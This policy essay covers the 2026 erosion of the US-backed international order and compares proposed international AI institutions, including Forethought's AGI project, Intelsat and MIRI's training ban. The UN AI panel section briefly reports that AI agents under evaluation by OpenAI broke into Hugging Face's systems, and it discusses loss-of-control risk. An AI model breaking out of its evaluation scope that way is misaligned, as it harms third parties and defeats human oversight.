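The bluntest statement that the order is over came from Canada, which had supported the order and is one of the allies exposed to American tariffs. In *Davos 2026*, Prime Minister Mark Carney (2026) told the World Economic Forum on 20 January that the world was "in the midst of a rupture, not a transition".

Carney borrowed an example from the Czech dissident Václav Havel about a greengrocer who displays a communist slogan he doesn't believe in order to avoid trouble. The system lasts because every other shopkeeper does the same. Carney said countries like Canada had treated the rules-based order this way. They knew the story told about it was "partially false", since the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them. But they went along with it because American power provided open sea lanes, stable finance and collective security. In his view the bargain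 failed when great powers began using tariffs, finance and supply chains to coerce countries that had come to depend on them.

Most of this concerns American leadership and the honesty of liberal norms. Carney also said the UN and the World Trade Organization were under threat, but listed the UN Charter's limits on the use of force among the principles Canada would keep. He wants middle powers (countries with some influence but no hope of dominating) to form different coalitions for different problems. Canada had signed 12 trade and security deals in six months, as well as new partnerships with China and Qatar. He hopes to link the European Union with a Pacific trade bloc, which would create a market of 1.5 billion people.

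His "rupture" was less complete than the word implies. He planned to organise buyers of critical minerals around the G7 and called Canada's commitment to NATO "unwavering", and the United States belongs to both. Middle powers may be able to trade without the United States, but they still need its help to defend themselves.

### American withdrawals and the UN's money

Trump's withdrawal list named 31 UN bodies and 35 others, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The list included UN Women and the treaty behind the annual climate talks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). The United States had separately ordered its withdrawal from the UN Human Rights Council and the WHO, and it left the WHO in January 2026.

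The United States remains in 11 of the UN's 15 specialised agencies, including the IMF and the World Bank, and keeps its permanent seat on the Security Council. It has therefore kept every membership that gives it a veto. Vetoes can't fully explain which memberships it kept, because it also stayed in the International Civil Aviation Organization, where it has one vote like every other member. It presumably stayed there because it finds common rules for air travel useful.

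Unpaid dues have done more immediate damage than the withdrawals. The United States is responsible for 22% of the UN's regular budget but paid nothing towards it in 2025, according to congressional testimony by Peter Yeo (2026), who leads a group that campaigns for American support of the UN. He said this left the country with 95% of the arrears to that budget. By February 2026 it had paid about $160 million of the nearly $4 billion it owed the UN in total, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026).

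The UN cut its regular budget by about 7%, to $3.45 billion, and abolished some 2,900 posts on 1 January 2026 (*The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*, 2026). In October 2025 it had begun withdrawing a quarter of its peacekeepers, more than 13,000 people according to Yeo. Officials warned in May that cash for the regular budget would run out in mid-August.

On 30 June the General Assembly gave the UN more time before it ran out of cash by suspending an old rule, according to The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026). The rule had required the UN to credit members with unspent money, even when it was unspent because members had never paid it. In August the American government planned to pay $725 million, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. Its regular-budget arrears fell from about $2 billion in July to $1.31 billion on 30 September, roughly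 the drop such a payment would produce. It owed another $2.95 billion for peacekeeping.

Some of this debt predates the present crisis. In 1994 Congress capped American payments for peacekeeping at 25% of the total, below the share the UN charges, and the difference has been accumulating. The United States has also used arrears as leverage before. It withheld large sums in the 1990s, and Congress released much of the money in return for reforms, including a cut in the American share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%.

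Congress has again only partly followed the president. In January 2026 both houses agreed to fund UN programmes that the White House wanted to eliminate, and the administration pledged $2 billion for humanitarian relief through the UN, according to Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes*. The United States appears to want a smaller UN under firmer American control. That is strong evidence that it has stopped leading as it once did, but weaker evidence that it intends to leave.

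The evidence on liberal norms is clearer. American governments used to defend human rights and development goals at the UN. They hypocritically made exceptions for themselves and their friends, but still accepted that they ought to follow the rules. The Trump administration has stopped accepting this. In March 2025 it said that it "rejects and denounces" the UN's goals for reducing poverty, hunger and inequality by 2030. According to CSIS, it will also no longer support human rights norms the United States had traditionally championed.

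### International law without American backing

*The End of the U.S.-Backed International Order*, by Monica Hakimi and Jacob Katz Cogan (*American Journal of International Law*, 2025), explains why this should worry even people who dislike American dominance. Hakimi and Cogan argue that law and power have supported each other, although international lawyers often treat power as the enemy of law. Law gives a policy legitimacy that a powerful state cannot give it alone, but relies on such states to carry the policy out. Powerful states and those who make the law therefore have a reason to adapt to each other, as long as neither side demands too much.

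They describe four features of the legal system that grew up with American support. Governments used law for an unusually wide range of matters and relied heavily on permanent institutions. The rules protected states and their borders, and also regulated what governments did at home in areas such as trade and human rights. All four features took money and effort to maintain. In the 2022 fiscal year, the United States gave more than $21 billion to 179 international organisations and similar bodies.

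Hakimi and Cogan's most important example is the ban on annexation. In 1991 the United States led the war that reversed Iraq's annexation of Kuwait, and it armed Ukraine after Russia's invasion in 2022. It also broke or stretched the rules on force when it chose to, most obviously in Iraq in 2003. Without defending that record, Hakimi and Cogan argue that partial American support for the rules still did a great deal, and that new powers, some with illiberal aims, will shape whatever law comes next.

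They say that they assume American decline and do not try to prove it. Events since they wrote suggest that their argument needs to distinguish between a country that has become too weak to enforce a rule and one that has changed its mind and can actively break it. In 2026 the United States had the strength to attack Iran and to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, so the change was mostly one of purpose.

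### Is the ban on conquest failing?

Article 2(4) of the Charter bans the use of force against another state's territory or independence. The war on Iran and the seizure of Maduro bear on this broad ban, which powerful states have broken many times since 1945. Global Governance Forum's *Beyond Dog-Eat-Dog* (2026) argues that the states responsible for keeping the peace have lost the authority to hold others to the rules by committing such breaches. But the United States did not claim Iranian or Venezuelan land, so we can learn little about conquest from either case.

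Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in September 2022. In October 2022 the General Assembly declared the four later annexations invalid by 143 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Judged by whether other states recognized the annexations, the rule against taking territory by force was holding up well.

It has weakened since, mainly because the American position changed. In February 2025 a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine's territorial integrity passed by only 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions, and the United States joined Russia in voting against it. Under an American peace plan that leaked that November, the United States would have recognised Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as "de facto" Russian. De facto recognition means accepting that Russia controls the land without agreeing that it owns it, which might still be enough to satisfy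 a conqueror.

The United States had already recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara in 2020, and President Biden reversed neither decision. The demand for Greenland went further, because it concerned an ally's territory. If the United States or several other large countries formally recognised Russia's gains, that would be much better evidence of the ban's failure than another invasion would be.

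### China and the middle powers

China has not tried to replace the UN, and it has good reason to defend a Charter that gives it a veto. In September 2025 President Xi Jinping announced a "Global Governance Initiative" that promised to uphold the UN's central place, and earlier that year China pledged an extra $500 million over five years to the WHO.

China, the second-largest contributor to the regular budget, has been less helpful as a payer. It finished paying its 2024 dues four days before the end of that year, and in July 2026 it still owed about $430 million for that year. China does eventually pay, but late payment causes some of the same cash problems as non-payment.

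Ikenberry thinks China also wants to keep the world trading system, but he sees two limits on its leadership. Its trade surplus of about $1.2 trillion creates resentment, and the concentration of power in its government makes democracies such as Japan, India and Germany wary of following it. He expects these democracies to look for a path between Washington and Beijing, as Carney proposed.

Smaller and middle-sized states have mostly criticised the failure to fund the UN rather than the UN itself. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries, complained about "one Member State" that could afford to pay and didn't, according to the United Nations. In October India called the level of unpaid dues "unacceptably high", according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). India is still campaigning for a seat on the Security Council,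 which suggests it does not think the UN is dying.

### Does survival without influence count as durability?

An institution's survival on paper is little evidence of its durability if its members would not notice its absence. The League of Nations, for example, still existed in its last years but was idle.

But the Security Council's history shows that an institution can regain lost influence. The Council adopted 646 resolutions from 1946 to the end of 1989, or about 15 a year, because Cold War rivalry blocked so much of its work. It adopted another 2,157 by 17 November 2025, about 60 a year, under the same voting rules. Counting resolutions is a crude measure, but the Council clearly became more active. In 1990 the United States asked the Council to authorise force to free Kuwait, although, as Hakimi and Cogan point out, Washington could have acted without it in collective self-defence.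 None of this required a new charter, which would have been very difficult to negotiate in 1990.

A similar recovery may be harder now. The Cold War Security Council needed better relations between its leading members, while the present UN also needs money, peacekeepers and a United States that others trust to stay. Still, the UN's formal survival keeps recovery possible. It also lets the permanent five neglect the UN for years without losing the right to block its decisions when it matters to them again. A country such as Ukraine, which needs protection now, gets almost nothing from the Charter's durability.

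The American debt shows how lopsided this is. The United States owed $4.26 billion at the end of September, almost two years of its dues for the regular budget and peacekeeping, which are about $2.2 billion a year at current rates. That is close to the two-year limit in Article 19, which the United States decided not to enforce against the Soviet Union in 1965. The UN's calculation may differ, and the Assembly might again avoid a confrontation. Even if the Assembly enforced the limit, the United States would lose only its Assembly vote and would keep its Security Council veto.

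## AI institutions founded and proposed since 2023, and their rules for change

Governments have founded several international AI bodies since 2023 but have given them little power. The UN's new AI bodies, a European convention and a network of national AI institutes do not reserve special rights for a few states. Another body, led by China, is still being set up. Researchers have proposed much stronger institutions, which would restrict the training of the most capable AI systems or take it over. One plan, from Forethought, would give the United States a veto like the one it has at the IMF, but would also commit members to negotiate a replacement.

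### Bodies with little to entrench

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance in one resolution. The panel's 40 members serve for three years as individual experts. The United States opposed the list of members in February 2026, but the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September it examined a breach in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. The panel can publish such warnings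 but cannot make OpenAI or the American government act on them.

The first Global Dialogue on AI brought governments, companies, academics and campaigners to Geneva for two days in July, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). New co-chairs are preparing the second, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

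The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the convention does not cover national defence (Council of Europe, 2024). The United States and Britain were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) accompanied a proposal that the European Union join too.

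The network of AI institutes is the least formal of these arrangements. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 so that their government institutes could compare ways of testing AI models. It has no treaty, so its members needed only to agree among themselves when they dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025.

| | UN panel and dialogue | Council of Europe convention | Network of AI institutes |
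|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 experts on the panel; every UN member can attend the dialogue | States that ratify, and the EU if it does | Nine countries and the EU at the start |
| Voting | The dialogue takes no binding votes | A conference of the parties, which sets its procedure by consensus | No formal votes |
| Changing the rules | Another Assembly resolution | Approval by the Council of Europe's ministers, then acceptance by every party | Agreement among the members |
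| Review | Feeds into a wider UN review in the session that starts in September 2027 | The conference can discuss amendments | No fixed date |
| Leaving | A state can stay away | About three months' notice | A member can stop taking part |
| Entrenched rule | None | Any party can block an amendment | None |

The convention is the only one of these that is hard to amend. Its non-European parties have no vote among the ministers, but any party can block an amendment by not accepting it. Unlike the UN Charter, the convention therefore protects every party equally, but this protection matters less because the duties are general and a party can leave within months.

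The UN panel has the opposite weakness, since a majority of the Assembly can rewrite its mandate without a veto from any permanent member, so it can also weaken the panel. Tony Oweke, who used to represent 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels "lose authority and wither" unless they balance scientific independence with political support.

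### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia and ten African states among the founders. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

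China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, making China the first country to do so, according to Beijing Daily. By then there were 38 founding members, Xinhua reported three days later. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Its objectives include widening access to AI technology and promoting safe and ethical AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, a regional communications body. China says it will concentrate on practical help for developing countries.

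Xinhua's reports cover the organisation's aims and headquarters, but not how members will vote, amend the agreement or leave, so it is unclear whether China has an entrenched right. Russia must notify the Chinese government of its acceptance, but this is little evidence of such a right, since the United States performs the same clerical task for the UN Charter. China might take a veto through weighted voting, as it did in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. It might equally accept one vote, like every other member, and rely on its money and its role as host. If the organisation mostly gives away training and technology, whoever pays for these will probably have more influence than the voting rule gives them.

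### Forethought's AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of governments hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would promise not to train rival systems and would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, but it includes a draft treaty, so readers can check how the rules would work.

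The plan proposes nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of advanced computer chips. Taiwan makes most of these chips, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group in the hope that China might then join. Taiwan and China could join later as ordinary members.

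Votes depend on equity, meaning ownership shares in the project:

| Holder | Share of equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing", which have not trained forbidden models or attacked members | 10% | Unclear for countries that do not join |
| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Only if the buyer is a country |

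Countries would split half of the 10% equally and the other half by population. India, with almost a fifth of the world's people, would get about 1%. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% evenly, New Zealand would get almost 2%. Forethought admits that the membership is unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries any real say over AGI.

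Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include which values developers give the AI, when to deploy a model, and any amendment to the treaty.

The United States could block any major decision, because the other members together would have at most 48% of the votes. It could therefore block any amendment that reduced its share, so its 52% is entrenched. Any four of the other founders could also block a major decision, by limiting the number in favour to five.

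But the draft treaty in the note's appendix leaves out the founders' test and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If every share counted towards the total, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points. The votes of all eight other founders would bring it to 67%, just over two-thirds. If even one of them refused, it would probably need votes from non-founders.

The allies' position looks worse if the total includes only voting shares. The draft does not specify whether it also includes non-voting shares, which companies can buy.

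| Who holds the remaining shares | Shares that carry votes | US share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all of them | 100 | 52.0% |
| Companies hold 10 of the 23 on sale | 90 | 57.8% |
| Companies hold all 23, or nobody has bought them yet | 77 | 67.5% |
| As in the row above, and countries that have not joined cannot vote | 67 | 77.6% |

In the last two cases the United States would have more than two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft treaty it could choose the AI's values, deploy a model or rewrite the treaty without any ally's support. Since the plan is to sell the 23% in stages, the United States could have this majority on the first day. The founders' test is therefore the allies' main protection, and anyone who adopts this plan should put it back in the treaty.

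The plan adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Leaders of all founding members would have switches to shut down the project's data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and six founders would have to agree to decrypt them. The draft has no article on leaving, but a member that left could presumably still count as a country in good standing if it did not start training large models itself.

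The whole treaty is an interim agreement. Members must make "definitive arrangements" within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI arrived in 2043, for example, they would have until 2045.

This deadline depends on when AGI arrives, which members may dispute. The draft treaty defines AGI strictly, since AGI must also do the work more cheaply than people. An expert committee would settle doubtful cases. Choosing the committee is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably choose it with its 52%. It could then delay the new negotiations, though not beyond 2045, by appointing experts with a demanding view of AGI. The draft does not specify what happens if members miss the deadline.

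### Intelsat and its interim agreement

Forethought modelled its plan on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first worldwide system of communications satellites. The history below comes mostly from Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T wanted to build its own system. Its satellites would have moved across the sky, needed expensive ground stations, and probably served mainly rich countries. The American government wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and preferred satellites that stay above one point on the Earth because they work with simpler ground stations. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other countries.

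American officials kept the talks out of the UN because they feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays and that developing countries would want one vote each. The officials instead negotiated with European governments, Canada, Japan and Australia, which signed an interim agreement in August 1964, only two years after the law passed.

Votes depended on expected use, estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1%, and new members could dilute this only to a guaranteed 50.5%. (The starting figure was probably 61%, since new members could take at most 17% of the votes and 83% of 60.1% is only 49.9%.)

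Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. The extra requirement fell to 8.5% for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and satellites if members had not agreed within 60 days. The United States could then go ahead with the support of those three countries alone. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

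The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the agreement was temporary. They had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for a better deal later. The United States understood this and tried to make the interim period as long as possible. The agreement obliged the United States to call a conference of all the parties to negotiate permanent terms.

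The conference opened in Washington in February 1969. Intelsat's satellites covered every continent by that year, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Japan and Australia produced a compromise in 1970, and delegates finished the new agreement in May 1971. It took effect in February 1973 and capped the American share of the votes at 40%, however much the United States used the system. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition lasting until 1979. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the interim agreement had ruled out.

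### Why Washington complied

The United States had most of what it wanted before the negotiations began. It had used its early control to choose the type of satellite and to get a global system running ahead of the Soviet Union, whose rival system started only in 1971 and stayed small. After that, a voting majority was less valuable to it.

It also still needed the other members. A telephone call from New York to Paris needs a ground station at both ends, and the radio frequencies were controlled by an international body in which every country had one vote. France and West Germany were by then developing their own communications satellite, so the Europeans had a better alternative than in 1964. Openly breaking a promise would also have pleased the Soviet Union, and the project was partly meant to win over other countries.

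These reasons are partly inference, because Forethought explains in more detail why the United States accepted a duty to renegotiate than why it honoured that duty. But they fit the timing well, and they suggest that the duty worked because American interests and the balance of bargaining power had shifted in favour of renegotiation. The duty gave the other members a date and a place to use their stronger position, but it could not have created that position.

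The United States also complied slowly and did not give up everything. The interim agreement aimed for permanent terms by January 1970 but stayed in force until they were ready, so the United States kept its majority for three more years. Under the new rules, its 40% of the votes was still enough to block the two-thirds majority the board usually needed. However, those rules also included a provision that the IMF has never had. All but three of the governors could pass a proposal regardless of how many votes they held, so a nearly united board could overrule the United States.

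Intelsat is a much better example of successful renegotiation than of a lasting institution. Fibre-optic cables and other satellite systems took much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### A one-month convention, a ban and a shareholding model

MacAskill has proposed postponing even the founding agreement until there is a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun. The United States would announce in advance what that sign would be. When it appeared, the United States would pause the development of its most advanced AI for one month and invite other countries to a convention to draft treaties for what was coming.

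Such a convention would have no permanent members or amendment rule, and each treaty would need its own rule for amendments. Its main advantage is that delegates would know much more about AI than they do now. But one month is very short. The Bretton Woods conference took three weeks and the San Francisco conference two months, but the great powers had spent years preparing drafts for both. A convention without drafts would probably produce general promises. If only the United States brought a full draft, other governments would spend the month reacting to it, much as the smaller states did in San Francisco. The United States could also resume development when the month ended, even without an agreement.

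The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless countries stop its development, published a draft agreement in November 2025. The agreement would ban AI training above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Forethought's limit, and would monitor much smaller runs. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were used. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Neither could make the ban work without the other, so each would have a veto in practice, whatever the voting rules.

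The ban would last until people could develop such AI safely, so its supporters would not need to win a vote every few years to renew it. The institute took its exit clause from arms control treaties but requires a year's notice instead of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's three months. A departing state would also have to give up or disable its AI chips during that year. Otherwise, a country could benefit from everyone else's restraint and then leave to build the forbidden system. But a state determined to build it might refuse to do so, and the coalition would then have to decide whether to use force.

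The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a much smaller break with present arrangements. His "open global investment" model (2025) leaves AGI to one or more companies, regulated by their host government, and encourages people and governments around the world to buy shares. Shareholders would vote under ordinary company rules and could leave by selling their shares. The plan needs no founding treaty, which is an advantage if AGI arrives soon.

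Only the host government would have an entrenched right under Bostrom's model, since it could change the law or seize the company. Bostrom recognises this danger and wants stronger protection against expropriation. But a foreign government that owned 5% of an American AI company would still depend on American courts and politicians to respect its stake. It might share in the profits without having much say over how anyone used the AI.

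| | Main members | Who could block a change | When the terms come up again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's project | Nine founders, then others | The United States, or any four founders if their test applies | Five years after AGI or in 2045 |
| MacAskill's convention | All invited countries | Depends on the treaties they write | At the start of an intelligence explosion |
| The institute's ban | A coalition led by the United States and China | In practice, either of the two | No fixed end |
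| Bostrom's model | Shareholders in one or more companies | The host government | Whenever the law or the shareholders change the rules |

### Interim or permanent terms?

The first argument for interim terms is the founders' uncertainty. In 1964 nobody could be sure which satellites would work best, but telephone service was already familiar. The founders of an AGI project would have to divide the benefits of a technology that does not exist yet among countries it might affect in very different ways. Koremenos's model suggests that states this uncertain about who will gain should want a short first term. An interim agreement also lets states begin before they have settled their worst disagreements, and a powerful state may accept limits for ten years that it would never accept permanently.

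Interim terms would also make it possible to correct a bad list of members, which is almost impossible under the UN Charter's amendment rule. Forethought's nine founding countries reflect the intelligence alliances and chip factories of the 2020s. If South Korea's factories stopped mattering in 2035, there would be no obvious reason for it to keep a founder's privileges. One of Forethought's aims for the project is to avoid locking in major decisions where possible.

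However, a later negotiation will favour whoever is stronger then. The Europeans gained from Intelsat's second negotiation because the American lead had shrunk. AGI could instead widen that lead, whereas Koremenos's model assumes that bargaining power stays the same. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to renegotiate if its dominance grows. Even if it is willing, its allies would have to negotiate from a weaker position, and the project itself might have weakened them.

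Today the United States needs Dutch machines to make advanced chips, and it benefits from foreign researchers. These are the allies' best bargaining tools, and Forethought suggests that the allies might even threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment to get the project started. Five years after AGI, the United States might be able to make advanced chips without the allies' equipment, and AI might be doing the research. The allies would then have used their best threat to get an agreement that was only temporary.

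Suppose an ally can get permanent terms worth 20 today, or accept interim terms and bargain again later. It expects terms worth 30 in the second negotiation if the American lead shrinks and 10 if it grows. Waiting is better on average only if the chance that the lead shrinks is above 50%. At 40%, the second negotiation is worth 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10, or 18. A cautious ally would set its threshold higher than 50%, because the bad outcome might mean losing its independence and not just money.

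The timing makes this worse because five years, though perhaps a short time for diplomats, could be a long time in AI development. The same Forethought note describes a scenario in which AI becomes 100,000 times more efficient in a single year during an intelligence explosion. The project could make its most important decisions about the AI's values and uses well before members met to write permanent rules. The United States also got its way on the early decisions at Intelsat, but other countries could still build satellites afterwards, whereas they might not get a second chance with AGI.

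If the second negotiation fails and the old terms continue, as they did at Intelsat, the United States can refuse every offer and keep its 52% majority. If the old terms lapse instead, the weaker members lose whatever protection they had, and the United States is free to act alone. Neither outcome gives it much reason to compromise. Even members with enough votes to end an agreement may not dare to use them, as with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995.

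Weaker states therefore have good reason to prefer some binding rights at the start. They could accept temporary voting shares but insist that certain protections last until they themselves agree to change them. Forethought's draft contains promises not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty and to give countries a fair share of newly valuable resources. But these promises are in the same interim treaty as the voting shares, so they would be open to renegotiation too.

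Permanent rights may be hard to enforce, because a state strong enough to dictate new terms may also be strong enough to ignore the old ones. The non-nuclear states have had a binding promise of disarmament talks since 1970 and have gained little from it. A right would be worth more if the weaker states could enforce it themselves. Kill switches and divided model weights are supposed to let them do so, but it is uncertain whether these would still work against a government with AGI. Insisting on permanent rights might also make the United States walk away, leaving its allies with no vote.

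The choice between interim and permanent terms seems to depend mainly on who expects to be stronger later. Interim terms are attractive to allies that expect to catch up with the United States, and risky for those that expect to fall behind. The United States should be happy to sign an interim agreement if it thinks its lead will grow, so the other founders should ask whether that is why it is willing to sign.

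## Where the comparison with 1945 holds and where it fails

Founders in the AI transition would face some of the same choices as those of the 1940s. They would have to divide votes before they knew who would end up strong, and any state that got a veto would have good reason to keep it. To that extent the post-1945 settlement, like Intelsat, is a useful guide to how founding terms work. But an AI institution might begin under quite different conditions from those of 1945, when the founders had nearly won a war, their governments controlled the weapons that mattered, and relative power usually shifted over decades.

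### Victory and its substitutes

The war largely determined who wrote the UN Charter. With a few exceptions, the sponsors of the San Francisco conference invited only states that had declared war on Germany or Japan. The defeated states had to accept the result. Japan joined the UN in 1956 and the two German states in 1973, and the Charter still contains provisions about "enemy states".

Unlike the 1945 settlement, the AI transition has no defeated party. An American-led group could write rules without China, but it could not expect China to accept them as Japan accepted the UN Charter. A serious AI accident might make governments as eager for an agreement as they were in 1945, but they would still have to agree on who should have a veto.

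Victory was not the only basis for special status, even in 1945. France and China owed their permanent seats on the UN Security Council largely to stronger allies who wanted them there. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not rely on a victory, and gave special status to every state that had tested a nuclear weapon by a cut-off date. An AI treaty could do the same for states that had reached some level of AI capability. But a lead in AI is harder to measure and easier to lose than a nuclear capability, since a nuclear explosion is fairly easy to detect and a state that has built a bomb usually keeps the ability to build another.

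In autumn 2026 the lead changed hands between companies within weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on an index of AI capability on 22 September, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) welcomed Google back among the top three companies after a poor spell. Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took first place on 28 October. A treaty that gave seats to the three leading companies, signed a few days before Google's return, would have left out the company that led a month later.

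How models rank also depends on the test. In late November a Google model led a ranking based on users' votes. That same week, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law.

All of these companies are American, so the leading country did not change. In early November, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 (Souissi, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, 2026). In the ranking by users' votes, the best Chinese model came 22nd (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026). A list of founding states would therefore have needed much less revision that autumn than a list of founding companies. Still, a 14-point lead is not secure, because Google's best large model had gone from 30 to 53 in about seven months.

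### How quickly would fixed votes go out of date?

Suppose an institution gives two states 60% and 40% of the votes, in line with their AI capability when they join, and never changes the shares. If the first state's capability grows by 3% a year and the second's by 7%, the ratio between them after t years is:

First ÷ second = 1.5 × (1.03 ÷ 1.07)^t

Those are ordinary rates of economic growth. If the first state's capability instead doubles every 24 months and the second's every 12 months, the ratio is:

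First ÷ second = 1.5 × 2^(−t/2)

| Time since founding | First state's share of capability at 3% and 7% a year | First state's share when capability doubles every 24 and 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 year | 59.1% | 51.5% |
| 4 years | 56.3% | 27.3% |
| 5 years | 55.4% | 21.0% |
| 36 years | 27.6% | Almost nothing |

The second state catches up after almost 11 years at the slow rates and after 14 months at the fast rates, so fixed votes stop matching the balance of power about nine times sooner at the fast rates.

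The procedures of the post-1945 institutions would be far too slow for the fast case. The IMF reviews quotas at least every five years. After five years, the first state's votes would be out of line with its capability by less than five percentage points at the slow rates, but by 39 points at the fast rates. The first amendment to the UN Charter took about 20 months from the Assembly's vote to the last ratification it needed. In the fast case, the state that was ahead when the Assembly voted would be behind by the time the amendment took effect.

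However, rapid progress alone does not make fixed votes obsolete. If both states doubled their capability every year, their shares would stay at 60% and 40%. If instead the first state's capability doubled every 12 months and the second's every 24, the first would have 86% of the total after four years. Fixed votes would then protect the weaker state for as long as the stronger one chose to respect them.

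AI might also speed up diplomacy. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how AI agents could help states keep their agreements, mentions AI tools for negotiation and for faster collaboration. These would help with drafting, but drafting did not cause the five-year delay in Congress over the IMF's 2010 reforms.

The prospect of rapid change may even be a reason to fix votes. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that after AGI, populations could grow very fast through digital citizens, or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. If every person had one vote, the country that expanded its population fastest could take control. Giving each country one vote would leave about 100 smaller countries each with at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought therefore prefers fixed weighted votes, though it admits they could eventually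 become very disproportionate. A regularly updated formula would follow the balance of power more closely, but it would also reward any state that found a way to inflate its score.

### Who would hold a company's seat?

The governments that wrote the UN Charter commanded their own armies, and the American government owned the first atomic bombs. Today, private companies build the most capable AI systems. This difference may not last. Forethought expects a government to step in if one of its companies became extremely powerful, because the government starts with far more force and can monitor the company. States would then hold the power again, much as they did in 1945.

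But a government that took over a company in a hurry would probably do it without other countries. It might also act too late. Forethought warns that a chief executive with AGI could outwit the board and the shareholders, or ignore them.

Founders could give seats to states, to companies or to both. Intelsat combined the two, in that governments signed the agreement and a private company managed the system. If a company had its own vote, the founders would have to decide in advance what would happen to that vote.

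| What happens | If the host state holds the seat | If the company holds the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies merge | No effect if both are in the same country | The merged company may claim both votes |
| The state nationalises the company | No effect | The state controls an extra vote |
| A foreign buyer takes over the company | The state keeps its vote but may lose the technology | Control of the vote moves abroad |
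| A revolution or coup changes the government | The new rulers inherit the vote | The company keeps its vote, if the new rulers leave it alone |
| The best researchers leave for a rival | No effect if the rival is in the same country | The company keeps a vote it may no longer deserve |

The UN has precedents for who holds a seat when states merge, split or change government. Egypt and Syria shared one seat after they merged in 1958, and Syria regained its own when they separated in 1961. China's permanent seat on the Security Council went in 1971 to the People's Republic, which controlled the mainland, and the Soviet Union's went in 1991 to Russia, which held most of the former Soviet territory.

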